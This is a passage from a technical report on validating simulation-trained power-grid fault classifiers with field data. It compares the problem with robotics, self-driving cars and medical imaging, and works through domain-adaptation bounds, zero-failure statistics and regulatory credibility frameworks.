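| CompDiff | 0.010 | 0.097 | 4.17 |
| RoentGen-v2 | 0.059 | 0.235 | 2.36 |
| FairDiffusion | 0.066 | 0.284 | 4.13 |

CompDiff reproduced the AUC-ROC almost exactly, but its underdiagnosis rate was off by nearly ten percentage points. As with the relay fault detectors, AUC-ROC did not measure how many cases the classifier misses at its working threshold.

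Two radiologists scored the images for realism without knowing their source, in a separate test on patient groups that the generators had not trained on. FairDiffusion's images looked nearly as realistic as CompDiff's, yet as a test set they gave the largest errors. Looking right to an expert is therefore poor evidence that testing a model on simulated images or waveforms will measure its error rate correctly.

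Generated images gave better estimates of AUC-ROC than real ones only in groups with few real images. In the nine rarest groups by age, sex and race, CompDiff's estimates were off by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.074 for a small real test set with at most a few dozen images per group. In the nine most common groups, the real images had an error of 0.010, compared with 0.038 for CompDiff. Generating more images cannot remove that disadvantage, because it reduces random error but not the generator's bias.

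These results all come from one classifier. The generator and the classifier were also trained on X-rays from the same hospital, so the experiment does not show whether generated images can predict performance at other hospitals. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that final validation still requires real patients.

### Archives, expert readings and follow-up

Researchers could find these errors because they had real images to compare with. The Boston archive behind RoentGen-v2 contains 377,095 chest X-rays, and the other collections let researchers test on images from institutions that had supplied none for training. The French grid operator's public archive is far smaller and doesn't label the causes of the disturbances it records.

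Medical images also usually come with an expert's opinion, because a radiologist writes a report as part of ordinary care. Moroianu and colleagues used an automatic program to extract their training labels from such reports, and they acknowledge that some labels may be wrong. The radiologist also reads the same image that the classifier receives, so both can make the same mistake.

A diagnosis is more independent of the original image when it comes from a biopsy or follow-up. In the human trial that VICTRE copied, biopsies confirmed cancer in 104 women, and biopsies or later examinations showed that the others did not have it. Labels for grid events are seldom this independent, because researchers often derive them from the same signals that the classifier receives. The closest equivalent to a biopsy is a repair crew finding the damaged equipment, but a temporary fault may leave no damage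 to find.

Hospitals often do not save the X-rays taken during operations, and they almost never record the camera position with them, according to *Rapid patient-specific neural networks for intraoperative X-ray to volume registration*. Gao and colleagues therefore used cadavers for hip surgery, since researchers can X-ray a cadaver from as many angles as they like.

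## How the grid case resembles the other three and how it differs

Like medical imaging models, fault classifiers label existing measurements. But they are about as hard to test as self-driving cars, because the events that matter most are rare and too dangerous to stage.

| | Grid fault classifiers | Robots | Self-driving cars | Medical imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What simulators often omit | Instrument-transformer errors, harmless switching, inverter controls | Deformation, realistic contact, wear | Sensor errors, realistic reactions by other drivers | Patient movement, effects of image processing |
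| Can a real trial be repeated? | Recordings can be replayed, but not the fault itself | Yes, though never exactly | Yes on a track, only roughly in traffic | Yes, on stored images |
| Cost and danger of a real trial | High: a staged fault stresses equipment and may cut supply | Minutes of staff time, usually little danger | A car and a test driver, with some danger to the public | Low for stored images, but a clinical trial takes years |
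| How soon an error shows | At the next fault or harmless disturbance, perhaps years away | Usually within seconds | Crashes at once, rule-breaking only if someone reports it | Often only at follow-up |
| Labels on real data | Few, and often inferred from the classifier's own inputs | Good, because an observer sees whether the task succeeded | Good for crashes, weaker for near misses | Plentiful, and biopsies confirm some of them |
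| Differences between sites | Every relay has its own surroundings | New rooms, objects and lighting | New cities, roads and weather | New scanners and patients |
| Safeguard behind the model | Backup relays, which act later and may disconnect more | An operator or automatic stop | A human driver, but only during supervised tests | A radiologist, who reads the same image |

Several of the differences in these rows affect how easily anyone can measure a simulation-to-field gap but have little to do with its size. Robotics is known for large gaps partly because roboticists can run the same policy hundreds of times and see it fail. Fault classifiers have far fewer known failures, but few researchers have looked for such failures, so the low number is poor evidence that the gap is small.

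Stored data give the grid its best chance of catching up. Researchers can test any number of models on grid recordings, as they can on X-rays, without putting anyone at risk. Hospitals are ahead mainly because their images come with labels, which the French grid archive lacks. Experts could label the recordings if someone paid for the work.

The grid's safeguard also covers only one kind of mistake. A backup relay can clear a fault that a classifier misses, although more slowly, but it cannot prevent a classifier from disconnecting a healthy line. A radiologist or a test driver can overrule either kind of mistake. A classifier with direct control of a breaker therefore needs especially good evidence that it won't trip healthy lines (security), which most simulated tests leave out.

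### A limit on field error

In all four fields, a developer trains a model on data from one source and uses it on data from another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much the error can grow. It applies to any model h that answers yes or no, such as a fault detector:

field error ≤ simulated error + ½ × distance + joint error

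In their notation, this is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(D_S, D_T) + λ

Here D_S is the distribution of simulated inputs and D_T is the distribution of field inputs. The limit also depends on the class of models the designer chooses from, for example all neural networks with a certain layout.

The simulated error is the share of simulated cases the model gets wrong, which a clean held-out test estimates. It isn't always small. Oelhaf and colleagues report that in EvEMTBench, the selected detectors missed about 19% to 26% of fault windows on two of the grids, even under familiar conditions.

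The distance is based on how often two models in the class disagree on simulated inputs and how often they disagree on field inputs. Half the distance is the largest difference between these two rates across all pairs of models. That largest difference is zero if simulated and field inputs have the same distribution, and it can't exceed one.

The joint error λ is the lowest sum of error rates on simulated and field data that any single model in the class can achieve. It is large if no model does well on both, for instance because the same signal is labelled differently in each. This may have happened in the frequency-event test by Kezunovic and colleagues, whose labelling rule probably selected some signals that their simulator would have labelled as line faults.

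To prove the limit, let h* be the best joint model. Wherever h is wrong in the field, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. The field error of h is therefore at most the field error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree in the field. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in simulation by at most half the distance. In simulation, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their simulated errors. Combining these inequalities gives the limit.

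In an invented example, a detector is wrong on 1% of simulated windows. The two models whose disagreement rate changes most between simulation and field disagree on 2% of simulated windows and 14% of field windows, so half the distance is 12 percentage points. The best joint model is wrong on 1% of simulated windows and 3% of field windows, so λ is 4%. The detector's field error is then at most 1 + 12 + 4 = 17%, though it could be far lower.

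More simulated cases can help a designer lower the simulated error and measure it precisely, but they can't establish either of the other terms. Measuring the distance requires field recordings, but unlabelled ones are enough. The joint error includes an error rate in the field, so estimating it requires labelled field recordings. A designer can try to reduce the distance by changing the simulator, as domain randomization does, but needs field recordings to tell whether the change helped.

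### What the limit can and cannot tell a designer

Ben-David and colleagues also give a practical way to estimate a closely related distance. The designer trains a second classifier to tell simulated inputs from recorded ones. If it mislabels a fraction a of the simulated inputs and a fraction b of the recorded ones, the estimated distance is 2(1 − a − b). This is about zero if the classifier can only guess and two if it makes no mistakes. The clustering check on the 345 kV network in the southwestern United States, which found that simulated and real events fell into the same groups, was an informal version of this test.

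A designer could try the same test with PROTECT-90 and the 12,053 French recordings. The second classifier would probably tell the two sources apart, perhaps by recognizing sensor noise that doesn't affect fault detection. Half the distance would then be close to one, and the limit would allow an error of 100%. The full theorem also adds an allowance for estimating the distance from a finite sample. For a linear model with six inputs and 12,053 independent examples from each source, that allowance alone is about 44 percentage points at 95% confidence.

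The limit is therefore more useful for identifying missing evidence than for calculating an error rate. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) similarly criticises λ as usually impractical to compute and often making the limit very loose. Its version replaces λ with the difference between the correct labels in the two domains, which a designer still can't measure without labelled field data. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), later limits keep the same basic form, with an error on the training domain and a distance between the two domains.

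A better algorithm can't remove the need for these conditions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, without labelled field examples, neither a small distance nor a small joint error alone guarantees success, even if every possible input has the same correct label in simulation and in the field.

One of their examples uses evenly spaced points on a line. Applied to a grid, the simulator would produce only the odd-numbered points, all harmless, and the field would produce only the even-numbered points, all faults. A model that divides the line at a single threshold can barely separate the two sets, so the distance between them is tiny. Yet a model that is perfect on the simulated points would miss nearly every fault in the field. Real grids are not this extreme, but a designer needs some field evidence to rule out milder versions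 of the problem.

The same paper shows that giving more weight to the simulated cases that most resemble field data can greatly improve one model and badly damage another, and that the available data cannot distinguish the two situations. Correlation alignment, which Kezunovic and colleagues used on the French line faults, adjusts features instead of weights. It too relies on unlabelled field data, and the team needed labels to find out that it had worked.

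In their cross-relay study, Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues found that the distance between a neural network's internal representations of the signals at two relays did not track error. They measured this distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of points as a whole. For fault-free windows, its correlation with the false-positive rate was −0.38, so larger distances went with slightly fewer false alarms. For fault windows, its correlation with the share of missed faults was 0.35, but the rank correlation was only 0.05.

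A network that flags nearly everything may map the fault-free windows into a small region, which would make the distance look small even though the errors are large. The team did not test this explanation. The correlations come from one training run per relay, so they are weak evidence of any general pattern. They also don't contradict the theorem, which uses a different distance and sets only an upper limit. But they are a good reason not to substitute a convenient measure of distance for a labelled field test.

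The theorem also counts every window equally, which is a weakness for protection. Suppose a detector makes 12.6 billion decisions a year and misclassifies 100 consecutive windows as faults each time the utility energizes a nearby transformer, which happens 20 times a year. It would be wrong in only about one window in six million, yet it would disconnect a healthy line 20 times. Even a very small limit on average error would not exclude such a detector.

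### Errors in open and closed loop

Robots and self-driving cars work in closed loop, because their actions change their next inputs, whereas a fault classifier works in open loop until it trips a line.

In closed loop, small errors can grow. Suppose a robot makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps and never recovers from its first one. For small εT, it spends about εT²/2 steps off course on average. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, it would get only εT steps wrong on average. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, these averages are about 5 steps and 0.1 steps.

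Training in closed loop creates a further problem. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a robot's policy can earn high scores by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. The navigation policies did this when they slid along walls. A policy trained this way can steer towards situations the simulator gets wrong. A classifier trained on a fixed set of waveforms can also learn features that exist only in the simulator, but it can't steer its training towards more of them.

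Feedback can also correct errors, as it did for the small car whose simulated copy moved inaccurately. An open-loop classifier gets no feedback to correct its mistakes, which can persist because successive windows overlap. In the PROTECT-90 tests by Oelhaf and colleagues, the longest run of missed windows averaged 475 ms for logistic regression and 8 ms for the boosted trees.

A classifier also becomes part of a closed loop once it trips a line. The current shifts to other lines, and their relays have to respond to a grid that the first trip has changed. Chile's blackout began with a false trip and spread in this way. The simulated tests are also least convincing for the period after a fault, because the simulator ends the fault without opening any breakers. The boosted trees gave a false signal before the fault in 0.011% of episodes, compared with 11.3% after it.

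### Should the gap be smaller than in robotics?

The best reason to expect a smaller gap is that engineers know the physics of power lines well. A line's impedance changes little from day to day, and a short circuit close to the relay causes a large, abrupt change in voltage and current. Friction and soft materials are much harder to model. Open-loop operation is another reason to expect a smaller gap.

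A relay also decides so quickly that some simulation errors have little time to build up. In *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy*, Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 connected generators with two sets of parameters. The frequencies settled within about three seconds with strong damping and tight coupling, but the machines were still swinging after eight seconds when both were weaker. In either case, the rotors would hardly have moved in the first 20 ms, so a relay's decision would depend little on which parameters were right. Wrong parameters would affect a classifier that examines ten seconds of frequency data far more. This may help explain why line-fault classifiers transferred better than frequency-event classifiers.

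The argument from physics is weaker where electronics determine how equipment responds to a fault. Solar farms, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, whose software controls how much current they supply during a fault. Manufacturers often keep this software secret. Mukherjee and colleagues write that calibrating a simulation becomes harder when controls are proprietary, when the source of an error is unknown or when the grid keeps changing. Robot manufacturers also keep some of their firmware secret, but a roboticist can send the robot many commands and record what it does. A utility has less freedom to test how a solar farm responds to severe faults.

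Differences between sites also make the grid case harder. Every relay has its own combination of lines, loads and nearby generators, and moving a detector between relays nearly quadrupled its false-positive rate even within one simulated network. Robots face new rooms and objects, but their developers can usually run trials in the new place before relying on them.

Rare and unrepeatable faults leave a simulator's errors uncorrected for longer, though they don't make it less accurate. A protection engineer can't keep testing and adjusting at will, as a roboticist can, and the surrounding grid may have changed by the time of the next informative fault on a line.

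The gap between simulation and reality is probably smaller than in robotics for ordinary short circuits near the relay, on a grid dominated by conventional generators. There is little reason to expect a smaller gap for high-impedance faults, areas with many inverters or harmless switching events. Even where the gap is small, a utility will usually know its size less precisely than a roboticist would.

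### Replaying recorded events in pairs

Several remedies from the other fields need only recordings. The most direct is to simulate each recorded event and give the recording and the simulation to the same classifier. Researchers have made similar comparisons with logged drives and X-rays of cadavers. For the grid, an engineer would reconstruct the network, its loads and the fault, run the simulation, and compare the classifier's two answers. As with self-driving cars, the engineer should count the two kinds of disagreement separately.

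Grid operators already replay disturbances to check their simulations, so part of the method is familiar, but matching the original conditions is difficult. Mukherjee and colleagues stress that the replay must start from nearly the same power flows, network layout and control settings, or the comparison will measure mistakes in the reconstruction. Engineers also often estimate a fault's location and resistance from the recorded waveform. If they adjust these values until the simulation fits, the simulated and recorded waveforms will match more closely than if the simulation were an independent prediction.

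### Correcting the simulator from measurements

Roboticists also fit their simulators to measurements. In September 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues proposed a version for the grid that keeps the operator's existing simulation and trains a neural network to predict its errors:

1. Replay a recorded disturbance in the operator's simulation.
2. Subtract the simulated response from the measured one at each time step. The difference is called the residual.
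3. Train a network to predict the next half second of the residual from the previous second, with separate outputs for angles, frequencies and voltages.
4. Add the predicted residual to the simulation's output.
5. When the grid changes, retrain part of the network on a few new disturbances, mixed with old ones so that it keeps what it has learned.

Predicting half a second at once limits the build-up of errors that occurs when each predicted step becomes the input for the next.

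The team tested the method on a 68-bus network, using 1,000 simulated disturbances for the initial training and 50 for the later adjustment. The best of the three models, a transformer, reduced the simulation's average error by 88%. Even here, the best model under the original conditions was not the best after the grid changed. An older design called an LSTM then did best, reducing the error by 85%, and the transformer came last.

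These results don't yet show that the method works on a real grid, because the "actual" grid was a second simulation with different inertia, damping and inverter settings. All the disturbances were sudden changes in load, so the test included no short circuits. A real grid may also take a long time to supply 1,000 useful recordings. Kezunovic and colleagues found only 89 frequency events in two years of US data using their rule.

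The method suits slow events better than relay decisions. It needs the first second of the measured response to predict the rest, and it works in 10 ms steps, or half a cycle at 50 Hz. It therefore can't correct the first cycle of a fault or, by itself, generate corrected training data for a fault that has never happened. But it could improve simulations of frequency events and oscillations, for which field transfer is hardest to establish.

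### Mixing simulated and field data

A designer can also train on both kinds of data, as Otudi and colleagues did with line faults. The theory of Ben-David and colleagues explains why this can help. If training gives weight α to the error on field data and 1 − α to the error on simulated data, then

|weighted error − field error| ≤ (1 − α) × (½ × distance + joint error)

With α = 0.8, the mismatch between simulation and field counts only a fifth as much as it would with simulated data alone. But the result then depends heavily on a small number of field records, so chance affects it more. The best weight depends on the size of the mismatch and on how much data of each kind the designer has.

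### Rank agreement and real trials

Rank agreement can easily be tested in the grid case too, because it requires additional models but no additional faults. A team that has tested one classifier on field records can run several others on the same records and report whether they rank in the same order as in simulation. The team should rank them separately by missed trips and by false trips, because F1 can hide a change in either.

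Running thousands of cheap real trials is the one remedy from the other cases that grid engineers can't use. A roboticist can wrap a robot arm in gift paper to check a predicted weakness, but an engineer who suspects that a classifier fails for 12-ohm faults can't create a series of them on a live line.

Harmless events are a partial exception. Utilities routinely energize transformers and switch lines and capacitors, so they often know what causes these events and when they will happen. A classifier with no control over the breaker could be tested on each one at little extra cost. These tests would provide well-labelled field evidence about false trips, but not about missed faults.

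## How much field evidence a reliability claim needs

A developer can truthfully claim to have tested a classifier on real data whether the test included ten faults or ten thousand. The number matters because a classifier can score perfectly on a small sample and still have a fairly high error rate. Missed faults and false alarms need separate calculations because faults are rare compared with normal operation.

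### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that a classifier misses a share p of all faults and that the faults in a test are independent. The probability that it finds all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of p at which such a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n above about 30, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They warned that such events could still happen even if a series included none.

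The simulation-trained classifier that identified all 58 field faults on a 345 kV network therefore has an upper limit on its miss rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/58), or 5.0%, so it might still miss one fault in 20. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take 2,995 faults without a miss, about 4,740 if the plan allows one miss, or about 6,290 if it allows two. The developer has to choose the number of faults and allowed misses in advance, because adding faults until the limit is low enough invalidates the 95% confidence level.

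An upper limit on the miss rate is deliberately pessimistic. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits in further predictions or decisions may backfire. They recommend using all the available information, including what was known before the test. If every miss rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected miss rate after 58 faults without a miss would be 1 in 60, or 1.7%. A utility that instead used the 5% upper limit in a cost calculation could reject a classifier that would probably do better than its present relay.

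For a simulation-trained classifier, however, most of the prior information comes from the simulator. Suppose a designer treats the simulated results as equivalent to 500 real faults without a miss. All 58 real faults in the field test then lower the upper limit only from 0.60% to 0.54%. Nearly all the confidence depends on the figure of 500, which is an assumption about the simulator.

### How long the faults take to collect

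At the rate China's State Grid recorded in 2020, a 50 km line averages one fault every 6.2 years. The 100–420 kV grids of the five Nordic and three Baltic countries averaged 1,682 faults a year from 2015 to 2024, according to *HVAC Nordic and Baltic Grid Disturbance Statistics 2024* (2025) by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. Multiplying each country's average by its share of faults on overhead lines gives about 1,030 line faults a year, including about 31 in Denmark.

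| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed, with no miss | One 50 km line | All Danish overhead lines | Overhead lines in all eight countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 370 years | 2 years | 3 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 1,850 years | 10 years | 3.5 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 18,600 years | 98 years | 2.9 years |

The true times are probably longer. ENTSO-E counts a fault whenever a component fails to do its job and this causes or worsens a disturbance, so some of these faults were not short circuits. Each fault would also need a usable waveform recording and a reliable label.

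Even so, a group of utilities could realistically collect evidence that no small utility could gather alone. About 33 grids the size of Denmark's would together have 2,995 line faults in three years. In western North America, WECC counted 1,223 protection operations in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, 2,995 operations would take about seven months, although one fault can cause several operations and some operations happen without a fault. Utilities that have kept their old recordings could start with those. Everyone in the group would have to test the same trained model, because faults on other lines are only indirect evidence about a model trained for one line.

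### False alarms per day

A detector that checks for a fault every 2.5 ms makes 34.56 million decisions a day. If one decision in 1,000 were a false alarm, the limit that Oelhaf and colleagues set for their simulated tests, the detector would raise about 34,560 false alarms a day.

This figure is only an illustration. Consecutive 20 ms windows share 17.5 ms of signal, so one disturbance can produce a long run of false signals that an operator would count as one alarm. The rate also comes from windows within a second of a simulated fault, and most of the false signals came after the fault ended. Of the windows more than 40 ms before the fault, which most resemble ordinary operation, the boosted trees wrongly flagged 0.006%, the convolutional network 0.023% and logistic regression 0.002%.

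Multiplying even these lower rates by the number of windows in a day is misleading. The trees' published rates imply about 80 false windows before the fault in one pass through the 9,022 episodes. But only 0.011% of episodes, or one per pass, contained any, so nearly all 80 came from the same event. Together, the episodes contain about 50 minutes of signal before the faults, so one event per pass would correspond to about 30 false alarms a day.

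That estimate is also very uncertain because it depends on a single event. Each episode has its own randomly drawn grid conditions, and the trees may have failed because one draw was unusual. On a real line, a detector with this weakness might give constant false alarms under such conditions and none otherwise.

Long records of ordinary operation avoid this guesswork. The zero-failure rule also applies to operating time, as in the RAND calculation for road deaths. If a detector runs for T years without a false alarm, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 3/T per year. In North America, transmission circuits and large transformers each average at most one misoperation every 33 years. To show that a detector's false alarms are no more frequent than that, a utility would need about 99 relay-years without one, or one year of operation on 99 relays. If each relay protected a 50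 km line, the 99 lines together would have only about 16 faults in that year. Even if the detector found all 16, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be 17%.

Ordinary operation also provides the field evidence that takes the least work to prepare, because almost none of it needs labelling. If the existing relays did not operate and the operator logged no disturbance, there was almost certainly no fault. Experts only have to examine the moments when the detector reported one.

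Fault recorders often save signals only when triggered, so the utility would have to record continuously or run the detector on live measurements. Continuously recording six signals at 6,400 samples per second and two bytes per sample would take about 6.6 GB a day. Running the detector live would take less storage, because the utility would only need to save the signals around each alarm.

A year without false trips is weak evidence of reliability if the line had few harmless disturbances, so a utility should count switching events and transformer energizations separately. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier trips falsely in no more than 1% of transformer energizations, the utility needs 299 energizations without a false trip. At 20 energizations a year per transformer, that would take about 15 years with one transformer but less than two years with ten.

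### Storms, lines and utilities

The zero-failure rule treats every fault as an independent trial, but records from the same storm often resemble each other. The same few lines may flash over repeatedly, with the same instrument transformers and nearly the same grid conditions. A classifier that identifies the first of these faults will probably identify the rest, so the later ones add little evidence.

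Statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size. If n faults come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, then

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a classifier finds all 300 faults from 30 storms, ten per storm. If the faults were independent, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 1%. With ρ = 0.3, the effective number of faults is 81 and the limit is 3.6%. If the classifier always finds either all the faults in a storm or none of them, the effective number is 30 and the limit is 9.5%. A test with no misses gives no information about ρ, so the cautious choice is to count each storm once.

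This clustering also appears in the Nordic statistics. ENTSO-E reports that Iceland averaged 64.5 faults a year but only 45 separate disturbances. Extreme weather in early February 2024 accounted for nearly 90% of the energy that Norwegian customers lost to grid faults that year. That figure measures lost supply, not the number of faults, but it shows how much one storm can dominate a year's record.

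Records from one line share its sensors and wiring, and records from one utility usually share its recorders, grounding method and climate. Environmental causes accounted for 54% of faults in Finland from 2015 to 2024 but 12% in Lithuania. A classifier's miss rate on a thousand Finnish faults would be a fairly precise estimate for Finland but a much less certain one for Lithuania. The DECODE project's line-fault classifier did much worse on French recordings than on data from its training sources, which suggests that such differences can matter a great deal.

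Overlapping windows are an extreme case of the same problem. Oelhaf and colleagues obtained 10.4 million test predictions from each detector, but all came from the same 9,022 simulated faults. They do not treat neighbouring predictions as independent.

### Fault types that a pooled score hides

An overall miss rate depends on the mix of fault types in the test. In the PROTECT-90 tests, logistic regression missed 1.99% of fault windows overall, but the rate varied widely by fault type.

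| Fault type | Fault windows missed by logistic regression |
|---|---|
| One phase to ground | 4.83% |
| Two phases | 2.41% |
| Two phases to ground | 0.18% |
| Three phases | 0.52% |

Logistic regression did worst on single-phase faults, which made up nearly three quarters of the 266 faults in Otudi and colleagues' two years of field recordings. With that mix of faults, it would miss about 4% of windows, twice the published average.

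A weakness in a rare fault type is even easier to overlook. Only 14 of the 266 faults involved all three phases, so a classifier that missed every one of them could still find 95% of the total. Even if it found all 14, its miss rate for that type could still be as high as 19%. At seven such faults a year, collecting the 299 needed to rule out a 1% miss rate would take 43 years. Three-phase faults usually disturb the grid most, so a developer should report their number and miss rate separately, even if the resulting upper limit on the miss rate is high.

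### Correcting simulated results with paired records

Simulation can reduce the amount of field data needed if it helps predict which real faults a classifier will miss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general way to combine a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. The correction that *Sim2Val* applies to driving data is closely related. For a classifier's recall, the trusted measurements would be its results on recorded faults, and the predictions its results on simulated ones, including a simulated twin of each recorded fault. The corrected estimate is

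field recall ≈ simulated recall + (recall on recorded faults − recall on their twins)

In an invented example, a classifier finds 99% of 10,000 simulated faults. It also finds 54 of 60 recorded faults, a recall of 0.90, and 59 of 60 simulated versions of those same faults, a recall of 0.98. Correcting for the simulator's bias of about eight percentage points gives an estimated field recall of 0.99 + (0.90 − 0.98) = 0.91.

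The recordings alone already gave an estimate of 0.90, so the method is useful only if it also reduces the uncertainty. For large samples, Angelopoulos and colleagues give these 95% intervals:

with simulation: estimate ± 1.96 × √(V_diff / n + V_sim / N)

recordings only: estimate ± 1.96 × √(V_real / n)

Here n is the number of pairs and N the number of other simulated faults. V_real and V_sim are the variances of the real and simulated results, counting a found fault as 1 and a missed one as 0. V_diff is the variance of the difference within a pair. When N is large, the method narrows the interval only if V_diff is smaller than V_real. If V_twin is the variance of the results on the twins and ρ the correlation within pairs, then

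V_diff = V_real + V_twin − 2ρ√(V_real × V_twin)

The uncertainty shrinks as the correlation rises. In the example, the correlation depends on whether the one missed twin matches one of the six missed recordings.

| Results on the 60 twins | Correlation within pairs | 95% interval | Recorded faults that would give the same interval alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No twins used | – | ±0.076 | 60 |
| 1 missed, but its recording found | −0.04 | ±0.084 | 49 |
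| 1 missed, and its recording missed too | 0.39 | ±0.070 | 71 |
| 6 missed, 5 of them with missed recordings | 0.81 | ±0.047 | 159 |

The last row assumes a more realistic simulator, in which the classifier's recall is 0.90 on the large set as well. These intervals are rough because there are so few misses. Even so, a simulator in which the classifier almost never fails gives little help in predicting its real failures, and using it can widen the interval.

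The method also needs the recorded and simulated faults to represent the same population. If nearly three quarters of real faults involve one phase and ground, the large simulated set should have the same proportion. If engineers fit the simulator to the same 60 recordings, the interval will be too narrow.

A high correlation between average scores can't replace correlation within pairs. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, for example, reports a correlation of 0.983, but it is based on the overall success rates of six policies. A simulator could match all six rates without predicting which individual attempts would fail.

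### A test on a robot arm

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a robot arm that picked up objects and put them in a container. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They then reproduced the real attempts in a physics simulator. The team scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp.

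One policy was trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and the other was a general-purpose policy further trained on seven objects. Each calculation used 60 real results and their simulated twins, plus up to 700 more simulated results for the tomato policy and about 2,100 for the general one.

| Policy | Average real score | Correlation within pairs | V_real | V_diff | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
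| Tomato policy | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| General policy, three easier positions | 0.983 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The gain is useful but modest, given that the team had to build and calibrate a simulated copy of the robot and its surroundings. More simulation would not have added much. When the researchers reused results to imitate a set of 50,000 simulated ones for the general policy, the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000, because the 60 real pairs then limited its precision.

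The gain depended on pairing each real attempt with the average simulated score from 20 slightly different starting positions. A single simulated attempt predicts a single real one poorly, because the same policy can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next from almost the same position. An engineer could do the same for a recorded fault by simulating it with several plausible values of resistance and location.

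The robot trials could not show whether the intervals were correct, because nobody knows the policies' true average scores. Badithela and colleagues checked the intervals separately by treating one simulator setting as reality and another as the simulation. Their own method remained reliable, but the intervals from *Sim2Val*'s method tended to contain the true value less often as they added simulated results. A narrow interval that too often misses the true value would be a serious problem in a safety claim.

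### When simulation gains nothing

Adding simulation did not help in the easier positions for the general policy, which nearly always succeeded there. Its real scores varied so little that subtracting an unrelated simulated score only added noise. *PPI++* (2023) reduces this problem by using the data to choose how much weight to give the simulated results. If they are uninformative, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the average of the real results. In theory, with the best weight and unlimited simulation, the method reduces the number of real trials needed by a share ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. That is 25% for a correlation of 0.5 and 81% for 0.9. The reductions on the robot arm were smaller.

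A fault classifier good enough to control a breaker would nearly always succeed too. Suppose it finds all of 60 recorded faults and all of their simulated twins. The difference within every pair is then zero, so the large-sample formula gives an interval of almost no width, which is wrong. By the zero-failure rule, the classifier could still find the twin but miss the recording in up to 5% of cases. Reducing that limit to 0.1% takes 2,995 pairs, and a test without simulation would need the same number of recorded faults.

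Pairing may be more useful for quantities that have a value for every fault, such as the detection delay or the margin between a detector's score and its threshold. Oelhaf and colleagues report that in the first window after a fault began, 47.6% of logistic regression's scores were within 0.10 of its threshold, compared with 3.9% for the convolutional network and 1.9% for the boosted trees. If margins were much smaller on recorded faults than on their twins, a few dozen pairs might reveal the problem before the detector missed a fault. But a large average margin does not rule out rare misses, so a utility would still have to count misses directly.

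## What to require before a simulation-trained model informs grid decisions

Regulators of medical devices and self-driving cars accept simulated evidence if the developer shows that the simulation is good enough for the decision at hand. Protection engineers have no comparable rules for machine learning. A utility can borrow the regulators' method, but it has to choose most of the numbers itself.

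### Medical devices: how much depends on the model

V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), is a procedure for deciding whether a computer model is credible enough for a particular job. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) extends it for companies that submit simulated results to the US regulator. A 2024 FDA webinar on the guidance describes nine steps:

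1. State the question, for example whether a metal implant will resist fatigue under the worst load doctors expect.
2. State the context of use, meaning what the model contributes to the answer and what other evidence there will be.
3. Rate the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision.
4. Choose the kinds of evidence, such as software checks, bench tests or patient data.
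5. Choose how rigorous each kind must be, given the risk.
6. Explain in advance why the planned evidence would be enough.
7. Collect the evidence.
8. Judge whether the results really support the intended use.
9. Report everything in one document.

Influence is high if the simulation is the only evidence and lower if animal or clinical tests also count. The consequence ranges from inconvenience to serious injury or death. The levels of rigour for a bench test might be one physical sample, several, or enough for reliable statistics, and a medium risk could justify testing several.

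The standard separates verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks that the results match reality. Only validation requires real-world data, so a utility could verify an EMT program perfectly without learning how closely its waveforms resemble those on a particular line. *In silico trials* describes a third element, applicability, which is the relevance of the validation tests to the planned use. For instance, field records from overhead lines would have limited applicability to a classifier for underground cables.

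*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies the standard to one model with two contexts of use. The model calculates how a titanium plate for broken ribs bends under load. In the first, the model is the only evidence that a plate with more screw holes is as strong as the existing design. In the second, it supplements bench tests of plates with new shapes. The consequence of an error is medium in both contexts, since a broken plate could require another operation, but the model's influence is high in the first and medium in the second.

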